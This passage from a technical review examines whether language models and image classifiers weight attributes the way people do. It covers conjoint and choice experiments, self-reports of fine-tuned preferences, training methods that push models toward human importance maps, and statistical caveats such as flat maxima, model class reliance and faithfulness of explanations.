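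The sizes of the effects matched less well. The models rarely passed, because too few of their effects fell within people's margins of error. Their typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, the median effect in 15 well-known conjoint experiments. Part of the error could arise because models apply their weights more consistently than people do, which would make their effects larger even if their priorities were the same.

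The effects also differed between models by more than sampling error would explain. The original studies are well known, so the models may have seen the results in training. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found as an upper bound.

A model might predict individual choices better if it had more information about each person. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built "digital twins" that looked up a Reddit user's past posts before choosing between products on the user's behalf. They report that the twins predicted users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. But, as with the three horse scorers, a twin could make the same choices as a user while weighting the attributes differently.

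### Price and quality

People's weights can change with the situation, so a model might match them in one context and not in another. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models against a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. According to the theory, someone who buys jam as a treat gives more weight to quality and less to price than someone who buys it as a staple. The value of a jar is

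value = quality weight × quality − price weight × price,

and the buyer chooses the jar with the higher value.

Sun and colleagues asked models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Each question followed a cue that suggested either a treat, such as having earned a small reward, or a practical, ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat cues than after the practical ones, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The direction of this effect is what one would expect from human studies.

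But a cue can change choices without changing either weight. Suppose the premium jam costs $3 more and scores 20 points higher on quality, with a price weight of 1 per dollar and a quality weight of 0.1 per point. The premium jam's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1, so the chooser picks the standard jam. Doubling the quality weight would raise the advantage to 4 − 3 = 1. A flat bonus of 2 for anything premium would also raise it to 1, with both weights unchanged.

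To separate these possibilities, Sun and colleagues varied the premium version's price and quality in small steps and fitted a regression to each. Leaving out control variables, it is

preference = a × cue + b × log(ratio) + c × cue × log(ratio).

Preference is the model's score for the premium option minus its score for the standard one. The cue is 1 for a treat and 0 for a practical purchase. In the price test, the ratio is the factor by which the researchers raised the premium price. In the quality test, it is the premium option's quality rating divided by the standard one's. The coefficient a measures any flat bonus, and c measures any change in weight. The theory predicts a positive c in both tests, because a treat should make price count less against the premium option and quality count more in its favour.

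This analysis covered 50 combinations of ten models and five kinds of cue. Both weights moved as predicted in 26% of the combinations, neither did in 12%, and only one did in the other 62%. If each weight had been equally likely to move either way, both would have moved as predicted 25% of the time, so the results barely support the predicted pattern. The models were not choosing randomly, though. Doubling the premium price made them choose the premium version 15 percentage points less often, and doubling the quality ratio made them choose it 44 points more often.

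The models included recent systems such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and smaller ones from the older Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The analysis of weights excluded GPT and Gemini because the necessary scores were unavailable. The cues did not consistently affect larger models less than smaller ones, so newer models may not behave more like people.

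A bigger limitation is that no people answered the same questions. The models are instead compared with what the theory and earlier experiments with similar cues suggest about people. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models have different decision mechanisms from people therefore depends on the theory being right and on these cues changing people's weights as expected. Giving the questions to people and fitting the same regression would be a more direct test.

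### Agreeing on attributes but not on the answer

In a conjoint study, everyone sees the same attribute levels. When people or models have to judge the attributes themselves, they can disagree because they see the attributes differently or weigh them differently. Two readers who agree that one answer is clearer and the other more detailed will still prefer different answers if one cares more about clarity and the other cares more about detail.

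Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated the two sources of disagreement. They gave 21 language models about 50,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same question, and asked which response in each pair was better overall. In separate queries, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's overall choices from its own attribute judgments.

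When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgments. This figure is from the main analysis, which excluded two models with severe position bias. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 judged the same plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently judged the other plan more insightful.

Although average agreement was high, models disagreed about some important attributes. When they preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, so some of their disagreements were about the attributes themselves.

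The models' weights also differed from one another. The correlation between two models' weights averaged 0.61, while weights estimated from separate halves of one model's data were far more similar, with reliabilities of at least 0.91. When Cao and colleagues fitted every model's weights to the same set of attribute judgments, the average correlation between models was still only 0.58. Differences in the models' attribute judgments therefore cannot fully explain the differences in their weights.

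Models from the same family can also weight attributes differently. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Weights measured on an older model may therefore not apply to its successor.

In a small study, seven people judged 23 pairs of responses. On the 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, the people agreed on 92.8% of attribute judgments but only 57.6% of overall choices. This is the same pattern the models showed, but 23 pairs are far too few to estimate anyone's weights on 87 attributes, so the human data cannot show whether a model's weights resemble a person's.

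The distinction also matters for image classifiers. A network and a person could give a horse-like head the same weight and still classify an animal differently because only one of them identifies its head as horse-like.

### Weights that describe the decider

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) fit the same statistical model to people and language models, but its coefficients don't measure attribute weights in classification. The researchers used records of how 4,307 Americans spent their time. They gave five language models each person's characteristics, such as age, race and income, and asked how that person would divide a typical day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities.

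For each activity, Qi and colleagues estimated how these characteristics were related to the time spent on it. They compared the models' coefficients with the human ones using cosine similarity, which suits these coefficients better than the mammal shares because they can be negative. Claude-3.7 was closest to people overall, with a cosine of 0.78 for work. DeepSeek-V3 had a cosine of 0.42 for leisure but negative values for work and for sleep and personal care, and Qwen-2.5 had negative values for all three activities. The study also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. Newer versions have since replaced all five models.

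These coefficients are for attributes of the person deciding rather than attributes of the options. If older people sleep more, age gets a positive coefficient for sleep, but that does not mean anyone considers their age when deciding when to go to bed. *XChoice* therefore tests whether a model correctly predicts how different groups live, which is useful for simulating surveys. For instance, Black respondents had a positive coefficient for leisure compared with white respondents, but the coefficient was negative for all five models. This is evidence that the models predict the group's behavior incorrectly, rather than that they weight attributes differently from people.

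Two details of the study also need checking. Whether someone lives with a spouse was one of the two characteristics on which Qi and colleagues found the most notable mismatches, but the prompt they print does not mention marital status. A model that did not have this information could hardly have used it as people do. The formula is doubtful too. It gives activity j the share

θⱼ · X / (sum of θₖ · X over all four activities),

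where X lists the person's characteristics and θⱼ the activity's coefficients. Qi and colleagues set all the coefficients for "other activities" to zero, which would make the predicted time for those activities zero. People actually spent an average of 349 minutes a day on them, so the formula in the paper is presumably not quite the one that Qi and colleagues fitted.

### Can language models report their own weights?

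*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the reasons language models gave for choosing hotels with the attributes that affected their choices. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the model. However, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the importance revealed by the models' choices and appeared in at most 0.7% of their reasons. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings did not mention position either. Brand, by contrast, appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons but accounted for only 2.0% of the revealed importance.

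Common sense can make such reports look more accurate than they are. Most guests care about price, so a model could name price correctly without any information about its own choices. *Self-Interpretability* avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each buyer. The training data did not include the weights.

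A regression on new choices showed that the models had learned the preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between learned and intended weights. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They also trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation of reported weights with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
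|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control, which shows that the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. If the fine-tuned models' reports had only reflected what a typical buyer would want, the original models' reports should have been about as accurate. The fine-tuned models must therefore have acquired some information about their new preferences.

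The extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is harder to interpret because those preferences were not random, so common sense could have helped the models guess them.

The correlations do not show that the models identified which attributes mattered most, because a model could do well just by reporting correctly whether each attribute counted for or against an option. If the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, reporting 50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one gives a correlation of about 0.87. With the same two values, getting the direction right 81% of the time would be enough for a correlation of 0.54.

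The experiment also does not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning the preferences may have made the models tend to describe them correctly as a side effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that a model retrieves a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring the process that produces a decision.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are now old models, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) partially replicated the experiment on newer Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models of different sizes in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. All the Qwen3 models learned to choose according to the random weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report them accurately. The Gemma-4 models showed strong accuracy only at 31 billion parameters.

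Accurate reports also came later in training than accurate choices. At an early stage, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore use a set of weights consistently without being able to report them accurately.

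Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a cause. They had taught each model its preferences by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. The ranges overlapped, so this measure cannot reliably identify whether a single model reports accurately.

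This suggests that accurate reports and choices partly rely on the same stored preferences, so the reports are less likely to come from a completely separate self-description. It does not show that a model monitors its decisions, since both tasks could use the same stored information.

Those gradients give weights to parts of the adapter, not to attributes, so researchers cannot compare them directly with regression weights. But the same models would suit this comparison well, because researchers chose the weights the models were trained to use. In the case of a buyer choosing between washing machines, researchers could find a direction for noise in the model's activations and compute how fast its preference changes along that direction. They could then check the result against both the regression coefficient for noise and the weight used to generate the training choices.

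## Training a model to use human weights

Plunkett and colleagues gave language models particular weights by training them on choices that followed those weights. A classifier's training labels usually constrain its weights much less. Researchers who want a classifier to weight attributes as people do therefore add human judgements of importance to its training, usually as an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Wang and Zhu's classifier had no such term. Adding one lets researchers test whether a closer match to human weights makes a model better, which they cannot do by comparing finished models.

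### Penalising gradients

The oldest of these methods asks people which inputs should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks with the loss

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for item n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if people marked input j of item n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term grows with the gradient on the marked inputs. The third term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on the relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

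Using log probabilities helps with saturation. With two classes, the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the class score. At p = 0.9975, this factor is −0.995, while the slope of the probability with respect to the class score is only 0.0025. The penalty therefore still works on items that the network classifies confidently, though it vanishes at p = 0.5.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

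Another of their tests used tiny pictures that a network could classify by either a rule about the corner pixels or a rule about the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-row rule instead. Marking 50 pictures (0.2% of the collection) was enough if every training batch included some marked pictures.

The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Researchers usually choose it by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses the shortcut will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

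### Pulling saliency towards human maps

Instead of marking what is irrelevant, people can show how important each part of an image is. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from an online game in which players revealed the parts of a photograph that would help a partner recognise it. They call their method the neural harmonizer, and its loss is

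loss = λ₁ Σⱼ ‖z(Pⱼ(g))⁺ − z(Pⱼ(h))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where g is the network's gradient map and h the human map. Pⱼ shrinks and blurs a map to the j-th of several scales, z rescales it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. Because of the rescaling, a network cannot satisfy this loss by shrinking all its gradients. It has to change where they are largest.

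For a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. The agreement scores are rank correlations divided by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the human players, so the raw correlations were about 0.19 and 0.48. Some of the agreement may reflect a shared preference for the centre of the picture. The average human map, which is the same for every photograph, agreed with individual human maps better than half of the 84 networks Fel and colleagues compared did. The accuracy gain may also have other causes. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe alone gave ResNet-50 and VGG-16 their published accuracy, but they mention no such check for the transformer.

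In a second experiment, which did not depend on gradients, Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 200 photographs and gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy followed a pattern closer to people's than the ordinary transformer's did, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is better evidence than the maps that what the network uses has changed. However, it does not show how the network would perform on a different kind of photograph, and the main accuracy results are all for ImageNet.

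### Giving a bottleneck model its links

In a bottleneck model, people can give weights to named attributes instead of image regions. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked a pathologist to rank 11 attributes as of high, middle or low importance for each of five types of white blood cell. For eosinophils, for example, the colour of the granules matters most. They defined the model's weight for attribute l and class k as

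ΔYₖₗ = |pₖ − pₖ without attribute l|,

and added a loss that pushes this towards 1 for attributes of high importance and towards 0 for those of low importance. The loss therefore constrains necessity. It also discourages the model from letting one good attribute stand in for another, which a pathologist might happily do.

On images like those used in training, F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) was above 99% with or without the pathologist's ranking. On two collections with different stains and microscopes, using the ranking raised F1 from 66.3% to 70.5% and from 54.5% to 58.4%. Gains were similar on skin photographs from another source, with a few losses of under 0.3 points on skin photographs like those used in training.

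A radiologist can also choose the attributes and let training set the weights. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) tested this on chest X-rays in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. The radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the attributes for six diagnoses. A decision tree that used these attributes reached an F1 of 0.861, compared with 0.631 for an ordinary network. But a small neural network given the same attributes reached only 0.678, so the list alone cannot explain most of the gain. The radiologist also judged the model's explanations of 60 X-rays and found most of them fully relevant. The explanations named the two attributes that the model was most confident were present, not the two that counted most, so the ratings are not evidence about weights.

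The same team's next model, XpertCausal, also takes the links from the radiologist. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a table marks the link between each of 11 findings and six diagnoses as strong, weak or absent. The model first computes how likely a disease is to produce a finding,

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …,

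with one factor for each disease present. Here η is the strength of the link and b the chance of seeing the finding without any of the diseases. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into probabilities of disease. The radiologist's table determines which links exist and their starting strengths, and training adjusts the strengths.

Suppose b is 0.1. The strong links ended up with an average strength of 0.73, so the probability of the finding is 1 − 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.76 with the disease and 0.1 without it. Seeing the finding multiplies the odds of the disease by 7.6. With a weak link of average strength (0.095), it multiplies them by 1.9. A finding with no link to a disease doesn't change its odds directly, but it can do so indirectly. The radiologist linked an enlarged heart only to cardiac failure, but linked opacities (cloudy areas) to both cardiac failure and cancer. If both findings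 are present, the enlarged heart makes cardiac failure more likely, which helps account for the opacities and can make cancer less likely.

XpertCausal reached an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned all the links from data and 0.683 for an ordinary network. The version with learned links matched the radiologist less well. Its weak links averaged 0.31, and it gave a strength of 0.46 to a link from a collapsed lung to the finding "unremarkable". XpertCausal's better agreement with the radiologist is partly built in, because the table rules out that link. Its gain in AUC may also be partly built in, because the findings and the diagnoses were both extracted from written reports using lists of phrases that a radiologist had curated, so the test may favor models that share the radiologist's definitions. Rafferty and colleagues did not test XpertCausal on X-rays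 from another source.

### When the weight changes but the reliance does not

A gradient penalty limits a model's sensitivity to an attribute only at the training items, so the attribute can still contribute to the score. For example, suppose every training photograph has either no coloured patch (0) or a full one (10), and a class score is flat for patch values below 2 and above 8 but rises by 5 points in between. The gradient for the patch is then zero in every training photograph, so the penalty is zero, but a full patch still adds 5 points to the score.

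Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that this is a general problem. For a simple statistical model, they prove that changing an irrelevant input can change the output even if the gradient for that input is zero at every training point, unless the function is very smooth. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at each training point but curved between them. Strong smoothing straightened the boundary, but smoothing can also weaken the network's response to inputs that should matter.

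They saw this weakening in a harder version of the digit test, in which a decoy filled half of each picture. After training with the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had shrunk both. A researcher who looked only at the absolute gradient would have concluded that the decoy hardly mattered, although the network misclassified more than a quarter of the test pictures.

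Leakage can also let a model match the human weights while relying on information other than the attributes. In Pang and colleagues' model, the classification loss also trains the attribute values, so the value for "granule colour" could carry information about the stain or the microscope. Increasing that attribute's weight, as the pathologist's ranking requires, would then increase the weight of the leaked information. Rafferty and colleagues train their attribute predictor separately from the diagnoses, so its training doesn't reward passing on extra information that helps with diagnosis. However, the predictor can still recognise an attribute by something that usually accompanies it.

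A model can also rely on the right attributes while its measured weights suggest otherwise. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A box in a corner indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. For one network, they scrambled everything outside the crosses during training, so it could not learn to use the box. It did well on the test pictures, but its saliency maps still highlighted the box. On medical images in which disease was correlated with the imaging site or the angle of view, training with regions drawn by experts improved accuracy when that correlation changed. But the networks whose maps best matched the experts' regions were not reliably the most accurate.

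Changing the disapproved cue would reveal these failures, as long as the changes are large and made to new images. They should include values between and beyond those in the training data. For a bottleneck model, the approved attributes should also still look the same to a human annotator after the change. If altering the stain changes the diagnosis while the granules look the same colour to a pathologist, either the stain has leaked into an approved attribute or the model has predicted that attribute incorrectly. In both cases, the approved weight does not describe what the model uses.

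### What a match is worth

Heo and colleagues also propose training on such changes. For each image, their method searches for the change to the disapproved region that most harms the network's prediction, then trains the network to classify the image correctly despite that change. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with this method and with the gradient penalty.

| Test | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Harmful changes | Both |
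|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits beside a misleading decoy | 15.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 96.9 |
| Leaves with the background blanked out, worse of two classes | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Harmless skin lesions without a coloured patch | 55.9 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Skin cancers | 79.6 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
| Six classes from ImageNet | 96.4 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

Human marks helped most where the training data supported two rules equally well and only people knew which rule would hold outside that data. For example, nothing in the digit pictures shows that the decoy is the wrong half to read.

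The results for the skin images are less clear. Half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers did, so a network that relies on the patch will tend to call any lesion without one cancerous. This probably explains why ordinary training found so many cancers and misjudged so many harmless lesions. Averaging the rows for cancers and harmless lesions gives 67.8% for ordinary training, 65.2% for the gradient penalty and 70.0% for both methods together. The penalty alone therefore mostly replaced misjudged harmless lesions with missed cancers.

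On ImageNet, the marked regions helped classify the test photographs, which resembled the training ones, and ignoring them lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Whether this drop matters depends on where people will use the network. A lake in the background is evidence that an object is a boat, but a network that relies on the lake may miss a boat on a trailer.

A model trained to use human weights may do better on shifted data for reasons unrelated to those weights. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined two methods that train a network to answer questions about pictures using the regions people consider relevant. Random importance scores worked about as well, even when they changed in every pass through the data. The extra term apparently helped by making the training data harder to fit, not by directing the network to the right regions. In a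 similar control by Pang and colleagues, random rankings gave 67.4% and 52.7% on the two unfamiliar collections of blood cells, compared with 70.5% and 58.4% for the pathologist's ranking. This suggests that the pathologist's knowledge mattered, although the 95% intervals overlap.

The pathologist's ranking may reflect what she knows about blood cells rather than how she classifies them. It is a set of stated weights, and doctors' stated weights often differ from the ones behind their decisions. This may not matter for training. A correct theory of what distinguishes eosinophils could improve a model even if the pathologist recognises them in some other way, and a perfect copy of her revealed weights would include her mistakes.

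When nobody knows which attributes a model should use, an expert can inspect several trained models and pick the one with the most sensible weights. Ross and colleagues produced such a set by training networks one after another, penalising each for large gradients where the earlier networks' gradients had been largest. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares.

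A human list of attributes can also help simply by being short. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) derives a bound for a simplified setting with d inputs and k attributes:

(extra error of bottleneck model) / (extra error of standard model) ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the noise in the labels and σ_C² the noise in the attributes. With 10 attributes, 1,000 inputs, a label noise of 1 and an attribute noise of 0.1, the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the standard model's extra error. With an attribute noise of 1, the bound rises to about half.

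If the attribute list leaves out something that matters, the bottleneck discards it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests adding a direct path from the image to the class. This can recover the lost signal, but the model can also use the path for shortcuts, and the weights on the named attributes then describe only part of its decision.

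## What a mismatch says about whether the reasoning matches

If a model and people weight attributes differently, it is tempting to conclude that they reason differently. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The measured weights are the ones that the model and the people really use.
2. The difference in weights affects their decisions.
3. A list of weights describes how a person or a model reasons.
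4. The difference comes from the model and the people, and not from the conditions in which researchers tested them.

Gradients can give inaccurate weights for a model, and people often misreport their own, so the comparison's first assumption may be false. The other assumptions can be false even if every weight is accurate.

### Different weights, similar decisions

Suppose a person and a network both score animals on two attributes, head (a) and outline (b), and call an animal a horse if its score is above average. The person computes 0.8a + 0.2b and the network 0.2a + 0.8b, so they rank the attributes in opposite orders. Both attributes have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If r is the correlation between the attributes, the correlation between the two scores is

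ρ = (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r).

If the attributes follow a normal distribution, the share of animals that get the same answer from both is

1 − arccos(ρ) / π.

| Correlation between head and outline | Correlation between scores | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 66% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 49% |

Opposite weights make little difference when the attributes nearly always go together, but when the attributes are unrelated, the person and the network disagree on a third of the animals.

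Psychologists have found that predictions can be insensitive to weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model improper if its weights are not the best fit to the data but come from another source, such as intuition or chance. In one study it describes, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. The correlation was 0.57 for a regression tested on new data and 0.60 for a model that weighted the ten measures equally. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each measure counted for or against a student, and the average correlation was 0.51.

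Dawes explains this with a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same output. The result requires each weight to have the right sign, and Dawes notes that it seems to hold as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated.

However, these figures measure accuracy, and two equally accurate sets of predictions may not agree. If each correlates with the grades at 0.51, the correlation between them could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1. How people combine attributes can also matter a great deal. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the coded features did predict it.

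Weights matter only when attributes conflict. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new handgun bullet, and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers weighted the three equally, combined them with ratings from ballistics experts, and found a bullet that all sides accepted. Dawes points out that all but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight, and the choice of weights could only affect which one.

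### The range of equally good weights

Since many sets of weights can be about equally accurate, it helps to know how far apart they can be. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose a way to measure this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They define a model's reliance on an attribute as

model reliance = (expected error with the attribute's values shuffled between items) / (ordinary expected error).

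A model reliance of 1 means the model does not rely on the attribute, and a value of 2 means shuffling the attribute doubles the model's error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance among all models of a chosen kind that are nearly as accurate as a reference model.

For example, suppose an animal's true resemblance to a horse is 0.5a + 0.5b plus random noise with a variance of 0.2. The models are all the scorers of the form wa + (1 − w)b, and their expected squared error is

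0.2 + 2(1 − r)(w − 0.5)².

If head and outline correlate at 0.9, every w from 0.18 to 0.82 gives an error within 10% of the lowest possible. The person (w = 0.8) and the network (w = 0.2) are both in this range, even though shuffling the heads multiplies the person's error by 6.7 and the network's by only 1.4. If head and outline are uncorrelated, the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6, and both fall outside it.

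When the human weight is inside the range, a mismatch may only mean that people and the network use different solutions that work about equally well. A human weight outside the range is more informative. If a person's measured w were 0.95 in the first case, she would be less accurate than the best scorers, or she would be using something not on the list of attributes, or the researchers would have measured her weight badly.

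Researchers can also calculate the range from a person's or program's answers instead of the truth, which shows how much that person or program could be relying on each attribute. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they looked for models that could reproduce its scores for defendants in Florida. Among the models that did this well, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race and sex matter less to the score than the other attributes. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relies on each group of attributes as much as COMPAS does. Allowing for sampling error, the ranges widen to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly.

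The same analysis would work on a person. Policy capturing gives one set of weights per person, but this analysis would give all the sets of weights that fit the person's answers about equally well. If a person's range of weights for an attribute overlapped with a network's, their answers would not show that they weighted the attribute differently.

Redundant attributes widen the range, because a model can get the same information from any of them. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which shuffles an attribute only between items that match on the others. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the person's reliance on the head from 6.7 to 1.7 and the network's from 1.4 to 1.2. Most of the difference between the person and the network was in their use of information that the outline also provides. This version also avoids impossible combinations, such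 as a cow's outline with a horse's head, but it is hard to estimate because few animals have the same outline and different heads.

Fisher and colleagues describe calculating the full range for neural networks as an open problem. Researchers can instead train many networks and see how much their attribute weights vary, as Bang and colleagues did on a small scale with their three smile detectors. Training finds only some of the accurate networks, so the true range may be wider than the observed one and may include a human weight that falls outside the observed range.

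### What a list of weights leaves out

Even identical weights do not show that two deciders follow the same procedure. Suppose three people rate how likely each animal is to be a horse, from 0 to 100. The first averages the evidence from the head and the outline, the second requires both to look like a horse's, and the third requires only one of them to.

| What looks like a horse's | Averages the two | Requires both | Accepts either |
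|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Outline only | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Weight of head** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Weight of outline** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The weights in the last two rows come from a linear regression on equal numbers of each kind of picture. For the person who requires both attributes, a horse-like head raises the average rating from 0 to 50. For the person who accepts either, it raises the average from 50 to 100. So all three have the same weights, but they disagree completely about any animal with only one of the attributes.

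Adding a head × outline term to the regression would tell these three people apart, with coefficients of 0, 100 and −100. It would not identify a fourth person who looks only at the head half the time and only at the outline the other half, because her average ratings would match those in the first column. Repeatedly showing her a picture where only the head is horse-like would reveal the difference, because she would sometimes rate it 0 and sometimes 100.

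Some procedures look different but always lead to the same choice. Suppose someone has to pick the more horse-like of two animals. She compares the heads, moves on to the outlines only if the heads are equally horse-like, and compares the legs only if the outlines are too. If each attribute is either present or absent, her choices are exactly those of a scorer that computes

4 × head + 2 × outline + 1 × legs,

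because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. The scorer uses all three attributes every time, but she often decides without looking at the legs. Her eye movements or reaction times could show this, but her choices could not.

A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that someone adds up weighted attributes. In another experiment that Dawes describes, people estimated the value of ellipses. The experimenters had set each value with the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for size, elongation and greyness. Every term in this formula multiplies two attributes, yet adding up the three attributes produced values that correlated with the true ones at 0.97. Psychologists call a linear model of a judge "paramorphic", meaning that it approximates the judge's answers without describing the judge's thinking.

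Weights also don't show how consistently a person applies them, so two people with the same weights can differ greatly in how well they judge. In the study of grades, researchers fitted a linear model to each student's predictions. The models' predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.33 for the students' own predictions. Unlike the students, the models applied each student's weights in the same way every time.

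### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should evaluate the two separately. Agreement with human weights shows only whether the weights a method computes for a model are plausible, though it is a natural way to check the method.

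A method that ignored the network and always reported the weights people gave in a survey would agree perfectly with people about every network, including one that relied entirely on a shortcut. A method that always highlighted the digit in each picture would also agree perfectly with people about both of the digit networks that Bang and colleagues trained, although one of them relied mainly on a coloured square. A faithful method should agree poorly with people about that network. Researchers who choose whichever method agrees best with people may therefore be choosing one that hides shortcuts. If they then use it to show that a network reasons as people do, their argument is circular.

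A mismatch is just as ambiguous, since either the network or the method could be responsible. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps can be inconsistent or misleading, and they average over many decisions to reduce the effect of occasional errors. But averaging does not remove errors that recur in every picture. For example, a method that overweights sharp edges would highlight the digit in every map, whatever the network used.

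Researchers therefore have to test the method without comparing its results with people's, either on networks with known weights or by intervention. They can learn about the network from its agreement or disagreement with people only after they have done this.

### Why a mismatch can still matter

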